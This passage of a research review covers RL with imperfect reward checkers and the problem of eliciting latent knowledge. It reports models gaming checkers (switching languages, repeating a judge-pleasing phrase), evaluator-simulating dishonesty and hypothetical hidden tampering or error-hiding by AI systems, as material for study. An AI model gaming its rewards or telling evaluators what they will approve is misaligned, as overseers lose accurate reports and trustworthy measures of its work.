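In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. They reversed every reward for a randomly chosen share of the questions, so that correct responses got 0 and wrong ones got 1. With 40% of the questions reversed, f and n are both 40% and J is 0.2. The model's score on MATH-500 still peaked at 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. With 50% reversed, J is zero, and the model failed to learn.

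J doesn't fully predict how random errors affect training. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the checker's verdicts were reversed on 30% of the questions, even though J was still positive, at 0.4. Lv and colleagues think that only models that already reason well can tolerate this much noise.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) explains why a model can learn even from questions whose rewards are reversed. Reversing every reward in a group flips the sign of each advantage. If this happens to 40% of the groups, 60% of the updates push the model in the right direction and 40% in the wrong one, for a net push of 20% in the right direction.

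The experiments used MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and scored models roughly by the share of tests their programs passed. Qwen3-8B's best score was 0.900 with correct rewards, 0.891 when the rewards for 10% of groups were reversed, and 0.864 when the rewards for 10% of individual responses were reversed. J was the same in both reversed cases.

One possible reason is that individual errors create differences where none exist. If all eight responses in a group are correct, the model should learn nothing from that group, and it still learns nothing if the checker reverses every verdict in the group. But if the checker wrongly rejects one response, GRPO gives that response an advantage of −2.6. Lv and colleagues had expected individual errors to do less harm. The evidence against that expectation is limited, because Plesner and colleagues ran the individual version only twice on this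 model.

### Errors that depend on the response

Real checkers tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of response. An error that depends on the content of the question or the response is a *systematic error*. A model can learn to avoid or provoke systematic errors, but not random ones.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic errors by adding them to a perfect checker. They trained two models to add and subtract several decimal numbers, a task that a program can check exactly. With the perfect checker, the models' accuracy improved from about 20% to about 90%.

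Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected every response in English, so at first it rejected almost every correct answer. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to write responses that the language-identification program misclassified. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Such errors do more harm when the model cannot avoid them. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the model learns nothing about that subject. Ordinary false negatives can also lower the model's final score. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained with a rule-based checker scored 51.82, compared with 54.46 when the researchers corrected the checker's wrong rejections.

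### Answer keys that repeat the model's mistakes

A wrong answer key causes a systematic error that depends on the question. If the key matches a mistake the model often makes, J is negative on that question, even if the average J over the whole training set is high. The same happens with a wrong majority answer.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested keys of this kind, taken from wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They started with an earlier study's dataset, in which every key was supposed to be wrong, but eight of the 20 keys they examined were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases a rule-based checker had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different format. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the dataset for such reasons, which left 12,769 problems.

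They then trained the same model on different mixtures of correct and wrong keys. Its average accuracy on mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Training entirely on wrong keys worked no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box. The trained model still beat the original on single attempts, but solved fewer problems when both had several attempts.

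Mistakes made by people also made trained models less accurate. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

### False positives that a model can exploit

A false positive is *exploitable* if the model can learn to produce whatever makes the checker accept a wrong answer. Suppose a checker accepts every correct response and any response written in a certain style, even if it is wrong. At first the model uses this style in 5% of its responses. Of those, 10% are correct, compared with 60% of its other responses.

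Before training, this checker accepts only about 11% of the wrong responses, so J is about 0.89, nearly the same as for the rule-based checker on MATH-500. But responses in the special style always earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0.6 on average. Training therefore makes the style more common until the model uses nothing else, and the model's accuracy falls from 57.5% to 10%. By then every response earns the same reward, so the model can't learn anything more from the rewards.

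If responses in the special style were correct 70% of the time, the same process would raise the model's accuracy to 70% and then stop. Egashira and colleagues observed both outcomes when they changed the checker to accept any response with a particular feature. Gupta and Joshi report the final accuracies as 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% when the feature accompanied sound reasoning, and 0.6% when it accompanied a bad method of solving the problem.

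In further runs with many other features, the outcome depended most on how often the feature appeared before training and whether responses with it were correct more often than average. Common features that went with wrong answers led to collapse, while rare ones became rarer and did little harm.

A checker that makes fewer errors at the start of training can even produce a less accurate model. In another test, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted any answer within a certain margin of the correct one. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer, and progress stalled. The researchers then removed half of the margin, so that the checker accepted answers that were too high but not too low, or the reverse. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up less accurate. The researchers suggest that the one-sided margin taught the models to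 overestimate or underestimate.

The same thing happens with checkers that nobody deliberately made worse. Gupta and Joshi describe a model-based judge that tended to accept a certain stock phrase. After training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of that phrase. In another study, five of ten training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into responses that contained no solution. False positives don't always have this effect, though. MBPP's weak test suites accepted some wrong programs throughout 800 steps of training, but the share of such programs did not grow.

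### Is an imperfect checker good enough?

Gupta and Joshi argue that Zhu and Kang's paper, from March 2026, and Plesner and colleagues' paper, from April, studied different errors, though their titles seem to contradict each other. Plesner and colleagues reversed rewards at random each time a problem came up, so a problem that pushed the model the wrong way once would usually push it the right way later. Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys stayed the same, so they rewarded the same mistake every time.

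Plesner and colleagues' own results support this explanation. They also trained Qwen3-8B using language models as judges, which predicted whether each program would pass its tests. Qwen3-8B reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each result comes from a single run. The judges also differed in both how often they erred and what kinds of errors they made, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

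They also claim less than their title suggests. With 20% of the groups reversed, the average loss was less than one point, but the margin of error allows a loss of almost three points. They don't claim to have found a safe level of noise, and they say their random errors don't represent a checker with persistent blind spots.

The type of error doesn't resolve the whole dispute. Random errors alone seriously damaged Llama-3.1-8B and some of the models trained under a penalty. It is also unclear how common each type is in practice. Zhu and Kang object that random reversals are a poor model of rule-based checkers, which always give the same verdict on the same answer.

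### Why random rewards can help

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training with random rewards can greatly improve a model's accuracy. This is unexpected because a random reward contains no information about which answers are correct, so J is zero. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by giving each response a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

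Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have improved the model by eliciting something it already had. Researchers disagree about what that was.

Shao and colleagues argue that training can strengthen a model's existing habits even when the rewards are random, because of *clipping*, a rule that limits how much one update can change the probability of a word. If the limit is 20%, a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code to solve problems in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code. Of those responses, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%.

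Two further experiments support this explanation. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin every response with a statement that it would use Python, its accuracy rose by 15 points without any training, but the same change lowered the accuracy of the Llama models they tried. When they turned clipping off, random rewards no longer improved the model reliably. If this explanation is right, training made the model use its best method more often without adding any knowledge.

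Random rewards may raise scores because of **contamination**, meaning that the model has already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this by showing models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On a new test that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. If this explanation is right, random rewards led the model to recall memorized solutions, and the higher score is weak evidence of mathematical ability.

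*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked inside models for the layers that switch them from reasoning to recall. But it counted a question as leaked whenever a model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Its results can help explain how recall works, but they therefore aren't independent evidence that these answers came from memory.

**Model strength.** Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the effect of clipping is too small to teach a model anything useful. They also found that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen2.5-Math can't explain. They think a strong enough model can improve even with bad rewards. That would also be elicitation, but of general ability rather than one habit or a set of remembered answers.

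The evidence for contamination is strong for this model and this test. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, Shao and colleagues found that rewards not based on correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they write that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". But the disagreement is unresolved, because more than one explanation could be right and the experiments used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

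Some of the gains may also come from unfairly low starting scores. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that adding an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without any training.

The same concern applies to the experiment with 40% of the questions reversed. Lv and colleagues' model started at 5% on MATH-500, but Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for Qwen2.5-7B in a different set-up. Much of the rise to 72% may therefore have come from learning to answer in the expected form. Noise reduced the model's improvement by about 5% if the starting score is taken as 5%, and by about 11% if it is taken as 41.6%.

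### Do correct rewards add knowledge?

Even when rewards are correct, training depends on what the model can already do. Rad and colleagues note that if a model never produces a correct response to a question, no response earns a reward and the model can't learn from that question. In practice, the model also learns little when correct responses are very rare. If one response in 1,000 is correct and the model writes them in groups of 16, only 1.6% of the groups will contain a correct one. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training strengthens solutions the model can already find but can't reliably create new ones.

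Some evidence suggests that correct rewards do more than random ones. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, training on correct answer keys increased both the model's accuracy on the first attempt and the number of problems it could solve in several attempts. Shao and colleagues found that a model trained with correct rewards used code more often at first, then less as it got better at solving problems in words. They suggest that the model was learning something new.

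The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has the ability in some sense, but nobody could use it. Training that makes the model solve the problem nearly every time could count as either eliciting an existing ability or teaching a new one.

### Remedies

Developers can adjust the training updates to compensate for a checker's errors if the errors are random and their rate is known. Gupta and Joshi report that one such correction raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats. With real checkers, it added only 1.2 to 2.8 points. It failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys even with the true error rates, and the only thing that worked there was correcting the keys.

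According to Gupta and Joshi, having a small language model recheck the answers that rules reject added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer.

Tao and colleagues combined rules with a reward model. The rules decide whether a response gets a high or a low reward, and the reward model makes small distinctions within each group. The model being trained can therefore learn from a question even when the rules reject every response. On problems whose answers are hard to check, this method scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 for rules alone and 54.6 for the reward model alone.

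Exploitable errors are harder to fix. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on some training steps. Doing this on every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the feature that fooled the faulty checker and learned to combine it with correct work.

Researchers can also train a judge to reject the tricks they have found. According to Gupta and Joshi, this prevented all eight collapses that had occurred in one set of experiments. But when the researchers searched again, they found new tricks that made the improved judges accept 9% to 31% of wrong answers.

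### Why accuracy before training predicts so little

Developers usually measure a checker's accuracy on a fixed collection of responses, which gives a rough guide to how well the checker will work in training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But in another, a checker that was far more accurate than Math-Verify improved the trained model's score by only 0.8 points.

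Testing a checker on a fixed collection of responses shows how it handles the responses a model gives now, but training changes those responses. An error too rare to affect the checker's accuracy at the start can become common if training rewards the model for provoking it. If one response in 1,000 provokes the error, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no example.

One way to deal with this is to update the checker during training. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a judge on responses from the model it would judge. It worked better as a source of rewards than judges trained on other models' responses or a larger judge without this training.

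Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the model's own responses at the start and end of training, and tracking the model's true score alongside its reward. If the reward rises while the true score stalls or falls, the model is probably exploiting the checker. Both measurements require a more reliable checker, at least for a sample of the questions.

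## Why good marks on checkable questions do not guarantee honesty on the rest

Suppose developers have a checker that never makes a mistake on the questions it can handle. They train a model until it answers all of those questions correctly, then ask it one that the checker can't handle. Even if the model knows the answer, it may not give it. It could have learned to say what it believes, or to say whatever the checker would accept. Both habits earned the same reward in training because the checker was right about every training question.

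### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* by imagining a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery, which is too complicated for the owner to follow, but the owner can watch the room through a camera. Part of the system, the *predictor*, takes recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people, and carries them out.

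Footage can look good either because the diamond is safe or because someone has tampered with the camera to show a diamond that is no longer there. To predict the tampered footage correctly, the predictor must take into account that the camera will stop showing the real room. In an ordinary sense, it has the information that the diamond is gone, but the owner can't tell this from the footage.

The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on easy cases, where people can tell what happened. For example, a weak AI system might operate the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. The developers hope the reporter will also answer correctly in hard cases.

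Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* reports what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude. Friedl and colleagues call this an *evaluation simulator*, because the evaluator doesn't have to be human.

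| Case | Is the diamond there? | What would a person conclude? | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: nothing happens | Yes | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Easy: a clumsy theft | No | No | "No" | "No" |
| Hard: a theft hidden by tampering | No | Yes | "No" | "Yes" |

In training, a person decides which answers are right, so both reporters earn full reward in the easy cases. More easy cases wouldn't distinguish them, however many were added, and neither would a test on easy cases held back from training. Someone who thought the two reporters equally likely before such a test should still think so after a perfect score. Adding hard cases to the training would make things worse, because the person would mark the translator's correct answer wrong.

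### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues formulated this problem mathematically in June 2026 using *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows show how facts, decisions and rewards affect one another. A fact is *observable* to someone if they have direct access to it when making a decision, and *latent* if they don't.

One of their examples is a model that predicts whether a program is correct. Let Y be the truth about the program ("correct" or "faulty"), D the model's answer, and o everything the model observes. A human engineer examines the program and reaches a verdict E. The model scores 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise.

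The model's answer D is *truthful* if D = Y, and *honest* if D is the model's own best guess, which is the y that maximises P(Y = y | o) according to the model's picture of the world.

A football referee can be honest without being truthful. He may lack information, as when he relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and sometimes repeats their mistakes. He may also have a false picture of the world, as when his linesmen are always right but he ignores them because he wrongly believes they have been bribed.

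The first result is that honest and truthful answers coincide when the model lacks neither. Suppose that what the model observes settles the question, so that the true answer y* has an objective probability of 1 given o. Friedl and colleagues build on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which implies that a model that performs almost optimally under every change of conditions must have an almost accurate picture of its environment. If its reward falls short of the optimum by at most a small amount δ, then

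P(Y = y* | o) ≥ 1 − Cδ

according to the model, where C is a constant that depends on the environment. Once Cδ is below one half, the model considers y* more likely than all other answers together, so its honest answer is the true one.

Rewarding true answers also encourages honesty when the model is unsure. Suppose a true answer scores 1 and a false answer scores 0. If the model thinks there is a 70% chance that a program is faulty, its expected score is 0.7 for answering "faulty" and 0.3 for answering "correct". Developers can therefore encourage honesty without knowing what the model believes, as long as the evaluator can tell which answers are true.

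### When the evaluator's mistakes are predictable

The second result concerns evaluators who make *learnable mistakes* in training. An evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, for some training question, the most likely truth given the model's observations differs from the evaluator's most likely verdict given those same observations. In symbols, the y that maximises P(Y = y | o) differs from the y that maximises P(E = y | o).

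Suppose the engineer often misses leap-year errors. A model finds one and is 95% sure that the program is faulty, but 90% sure that the engineer will call the program correct. The model is rewarded for matching the engineer's verdict, so answering "correct" earns 0.9 on average and answering "faulty" earns 0.1. Friedl and colleagues prove that every model that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest in such cases. They conclude that a model like this is an evaluation simulator, meaning that it gives the answer it expects the evaluator to approve.

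The proof covers only training conditions in which the evaluator makes such mistakes. It doesn't rule out a model that treats leap years as an exception and answers honestly about everything else. Real models also rarely earn the highest possible reward, so they may not learn all of an evaluator's mistakes.

Random mistakes do less harm. If the engineer gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, regardless of the program, a model that is 95% sure of a fault expects the verdict "faulty" with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so the honest answer still earns more on average.

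Random errors can still reward dishonesty if one kind is more common than the other. Suppose the engineer passes 40% of faulty programs but never rejects a correct one. If a model is 60% sure that a program is faulty, then by its estimate the chance of a "faulty" verdict is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6), so answering "correct" earns more reward on average. This engineer's J is 0.6, higher than that of the model-based checker on MATH-500.

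*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about AI systems whose evaluators see only part of what happens. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. If the user takes the absence of errors as a good sign, training rewards the assistant for hiding them. More generally, suppose the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator is not actually the best. Under the paper's assumptions, that behaviour must make the evaluator overestimate the results, sacrifice something real to make a good impression, or both. An assistant might make that sacrifice by filling its output with needlessly detailed logs.

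Christiano and colleagues mostly set evaluators' mistakes aside because they thought these were easier to fix than the ambiguity between the two reporters. Even so, the data has to be very clean, because the simulator can copy mistakes that the translator would be marked down for. They reason that if the translator takes 10,000 examples to train, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. Getting a billion examples without a single error would require a rate of about one in a billion. Audits of ordinary answer keys have often found errors in at least 5% of questions.

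They suggest that developers could reduce the errors that matter by penalising only answers that a person is confident are wrong, and by having an AI critic point out how that person might be mistaken. Developers could also recheck the few examples that influence the reporter most.

### When the feedback is perfect

The third result applies even if the engineer makes no mistakes in training. Suppose the training programs are simple enough for the engineer to judge correctly, but the model will later see programs with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Two different goals then lead to the same best answers throughout training:

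- Earn 1 if D = Y, and 0 otherwise.
- Earn 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise.

If a program has a subtle flaw, a model that pursues the first goal answers "faulty", while one that pursues the second, the simulator, answers "correct". Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method may produce the simulator if it does not distinguish between models that perform optimally in training.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't give the probability of a simulator. It holds whether that probability is one in a million or close to one. The paper's title, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, is therefore stronger than its result.

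The abstract also leaves out an important condition. It states that no feedback-based method that depends only on a model's behaviour can guarantee an honest model, but the theorem applies only to methods that are also indifferent. A method can use feedback on behaviour alone without being indifferent. For example, gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network during training, may reliably find one kind of solution before another even though both would earn the same reward. If it always found the honest model first, the theorem wouldn't apply.

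However, the paper's definition of indifference depends partly on what the developers know. A method is indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. So perfect marks in training don't give developers a reason to expect honesty on other questions. They need a separate reason to think their method favours honest models.

The theorems are also limited to questions about the value of a variable, such as whether a program is correct, and do not cover questions about what causes what. The first two results assume that the model's answer affects nothing but its reward, which fits poorly for an AI agent whose reports change what people do next.

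### Do people and models share concepts?

Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables. But a model might represent only atoms, or use messy internal features that match no human concept. Christiano and colleagues call this an *ontology mismatch*. If the model has nothing that corresponds to "the diamond", it isn't clear what an honest answer about the diamond would be.

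*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when a translation between concepts must exist. In the paper, two agents make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for the whole connection between the observations, so that once the agent knows its value, one observation no longer helps predict the other. The first agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever variable the second agent uses, only if the first agent's variable can be worked out from either observation alone.

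Temperature meets these conditions. In a gas at equilibrium, two distant regions have the same temperature, so measuring either one is enough to find it. Given the temperature, the detailed state of one region reveals nothing more about the other.

The diamond is a harder case. Suppose the two observations are a camera picture and the reading of a scale under the diamond. If nobody can interfere with them, either is enough to show whether the diamond is there. If a thief can fake the picture, the picture alone is no longer enough, so the exact guarantee fails. Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, which could hold if tampering is rare. But it limits the uncertainty only on average, so the translation could fail in the rare cases of tampering, which are the ones that matter here.

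Wentworth and Lorell point out that different neural networks often develop similar internal representations, and that many contain features people recognise. This is some evidence that concepts converge in practice. It makes it more likely that a direct translator is possible, but doesn't show that training would find one instead of a simulator.

### Would training favour the translator?

Training might favour honest models because they are simpler. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, and experiments in which strong models learned from a weaker model's labels without copying all of its errors. But they expect simplicity to help less against systematic errors. "Agree with the user" is also a simple rule, and it earns a lot of reward from people who like agreement.

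Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties that might make training favour the translator, and looked for a counterexample to each. A penalty on complexity can fail because the translator grows with the predictor while the simulator stays the same size. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, but that model doesn't get bigger when the predictor becomes more complicated. The translator needs only a kind of dictionary, but the dictionary can become large. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, for example, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules and finally to diamonds.

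Penalising *computation time* has a similar weakness. The translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to reason from the footage, but in a very large predictor the lookup may take longer than the reasoning. Christiano and colleagues thought this penalty more promising, because developers might find training questions that are hard to answer by simulating a person and easy by translating.

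The simulator also needs the predicted footage, which the predictor calculates last, so developers could penalise a reporter for relying on late calculations. This penalty could fail if a thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then decides whether to steal it. After the tampering, what the owner will believe is certain, but what will happen to the diamond is not. A reporter that answers as soon as it can predict the owner's belief would finish before an honest one, so the penalty would favour it.

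Another difference is that the simulator works with any predictor that produces footage, while the translator works only with the one it was made for. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to and giving nonsense answers with any other. If the predictor has a short description, this check is easy to add.

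Developers could also *compare answers across cases*. Suppose two thefts are almost identical, but the tampering is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case looks suspicious. The counterexample is a reporter that has learned to make its answers look consistent under whatever checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues admitted that this argument was "very far from watertight", and that some consistency check might give the translator a large advantage.

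They rejected a method as soon as they could describe one coherent case in which it would fail, so their counterexamples don't show that these penalties would usually fail, or that real networks resemble the imagined ones. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a method that works in every case is possible.

For language models, the simulator may even be the simpler solution. These models first learn to predict text, most of it written by people, so they already represent in detail what people would say. A model could adapt this representation to simulate its evaluator with little further learning.

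### Training on more than approval

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating facts from opinions before training starts. A reviewer's comment that a program works would enter the training data as "the reviewer wrote that the program works". Only things like measurements, proofs and the results of running programs would enter as plain facts.

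The model would also have to estimate whether the program works, and use that estimate to help explain why the reviewer wrote the comment. Users could then ask for the probability that the program works, instead of for the comment a reviewer would write about it.

This might favour honest answers because one fact can explain many records. For example, a fault in a program helps explain a bad review, a crash and a customer's complaint. But if all the reviewers have the same blind spot, their beliefs explain their reviews better than the truth does. The estimate labelled "the program works" could then come to mean "reviewers think the program works". Crash records would be evidence against that reading, but many questions have no such records.

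Bengio and colleagues assume that factual explanations will tend to win, and say that experiments need to confirm this. They describe what the relabelling has to achieve but don't give a finished method. They acknowledge that the model could hold beliefs it can't express in words, and that their design therefore doesn't fully solve the problem. Their separate argument that the system would be safe doesn't depend on solving it fully.

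Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to this kind of system. If they are right, the design can guarantee honesty only by making training favour honest models over simulators.

Harris and colleagues include a description of the evaluator's reliability in each training example, and after training, users describe an ideal evaluator. In one experiment, a small model judged whether a user had solved a one-digit addition problem correctly. When the user was wrong, saying so earned a reward of 1, and agreeing earned a reward s between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was, which corresponded to s.

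When tested with a description of an evaluator who was not suggestible at all (s = 0), the model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. In three of the nine training runs, the method failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree.

This was easier than eliciting latent knowledge, because training had already rewarded the right verdict whenever s was below 1. When nobody can check an answer, even the best available evaluator may reward the wrong one. The model would have to work out what a better evaluator would want without ever having been rewarded for doing so.

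### Looking inside the model

The impossibility results concern developers who judge a model by its behaviour. Developers can also examine a model's internal activations, for example with a probe trained to tell true statements from false ones. (Researchers have tested such probes with withheld answer keys.)

Access to a model's internals isn't enough by itself. In the vault example, the reporter has access to all the predictor's calculations but could still learn to use only the predicted footage. The same ambiguity affects a probe trained on easy questions, because "true" and "what people would think is true" give the same labels on those questions. Activations are more useful if they show which calculations an answer depends on, because that could reveal whether the reporter uses information about the diamond or only about the picture of it.

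### Giving evaluators more to see

Evaluators can also use better tools. Running a program on well-chosen inputs can expose a flaw that the engineer missed when reading the code, and a second camera can reveal that someone has tampered with the first. Each such tool lets the evaluator reward the right answer on more of the questions where an honest model and a simulator of the old evaluator would disagree.

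Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would be enough for a very capable system. If the system searches for actions that look good on every sensor, each added sensor is one more it has to find a way to fool. The owner would then be in an arms race with the system that is supposed to protect the diamond.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers having the person who operates the vault label the training examples. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator secretly uses number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 would see nothing wrong, but the operator knows what happened and can label the case correctly. These labels would penalize a reporter that simulates the observer, but not one that simulates a person who checks all 100 weaknesses. The second reporter would still miss any trick that no person could think of.

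AI systems could help people discover such tricks, through debate or by speeding up scientific research. But training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than finding an explanation that people can understand. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. If the vault's predictor has learned some physics that nobody has explained, a simulator of even the best-informed person would fail to report tampering that relies on it.

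## Testing elicitation methods with withheld answers

A method for eliciting latent knowledge would be most useful on questions nobody can check, but researchers can score it only on questions whose answers somebody knows. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) point out that an experiment on questions too hard for human experts would have no correct answers to measure progress against. Researchers therefore test these methods with withheld answer keys.

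Friedl and colleagues' theorems show that some kinds of training cannot guarantee honesty, but they do not show how often a method works in practice. Experiments with withheld answers can measure that, at least for the questions tested.

### A probe trained on consistency

*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) trains a probe without using any correct answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) bases the method on the idea that truth has a logical structure few other features share, because either a statement or its negation must be true, but not both.

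For example, the researcher writes the question "Are cats mammals?" once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the model's internal activations for each. The activations differ partly because one text is true and the other false, and partly because the texts end in different words. To remove the effect of the words, the researcher subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts in the dataset from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. The probe turns what is left into a probability that each text is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

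Training then adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The part in square brackets is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything would meet this condition, so the loss also includes the square of the smaller probability to penalize lack of confidence.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Inconsistency | Lack of confidence | Loss |
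|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so the probe may separate true statements from false ones without showing which are which. Burns and colleagues tried both directions on the test questions and reported the better score. They describe a way to find the direction without labels, but for their reported scores they used the hidden answers, though only to choose the direction. This choice can matter. Mallen and colleagues note an earlier analysis in which some probes with random weights scored well once labels were used to choose the direction.

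On ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered examples before each question, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models hardly reacted to the misleading examples, so the evidence that CCS copes with them comes from a single model.

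### Why consistency isn't enough

Other features besides truth have this structure. Suppose a probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to every question with an even number of words, and the reverse to the rest. Its loss is zero, the lowest possible, although it answers "No" to "Are cats mammals?" because that question has three words. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the same construction works for any yes-or-no feature of the questions.

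The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that they can be simple or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews, which CCS can normally sort into positive and negative, by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

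In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. With an instruction-tuned model, the result was as clear only when her opinion was much more emphatic and repeated several times. Still, a probe that predicts Alice's opinion is a small-scale example of the simulator that Christiano and colleagues worried about.

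Farquhar and colleagues also cite a finding that a much simpler method, which finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most, works about 97% to 98% as well as CCS. Much of CCS's success may therefore come from truth being prominent in the datasets researchers had chosen, and little from truth being consistent.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues tried to get around this problem with *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), the method they tested on the bloggers' posts. Before training the model on its own labels, ICM searches for the set of labels with the highest score

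U = αP − I,

where P measures *mutual predictability*, I counts *logical contradictions*, and α sets the balance between them. To calculate P, the researchers show the model all the labelled examples except one and record the probability it gives to the missing label. They repeat this for every example and add up the logarithms of the probabilities.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The labels false, true, false, true fit a single idea of harmlessness. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, P is 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.4. If the labels are instead false, true, true, false, so that lying is harmful but cheating is harmless, the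 model might give each only 0.3, and P falls to about −4.8.

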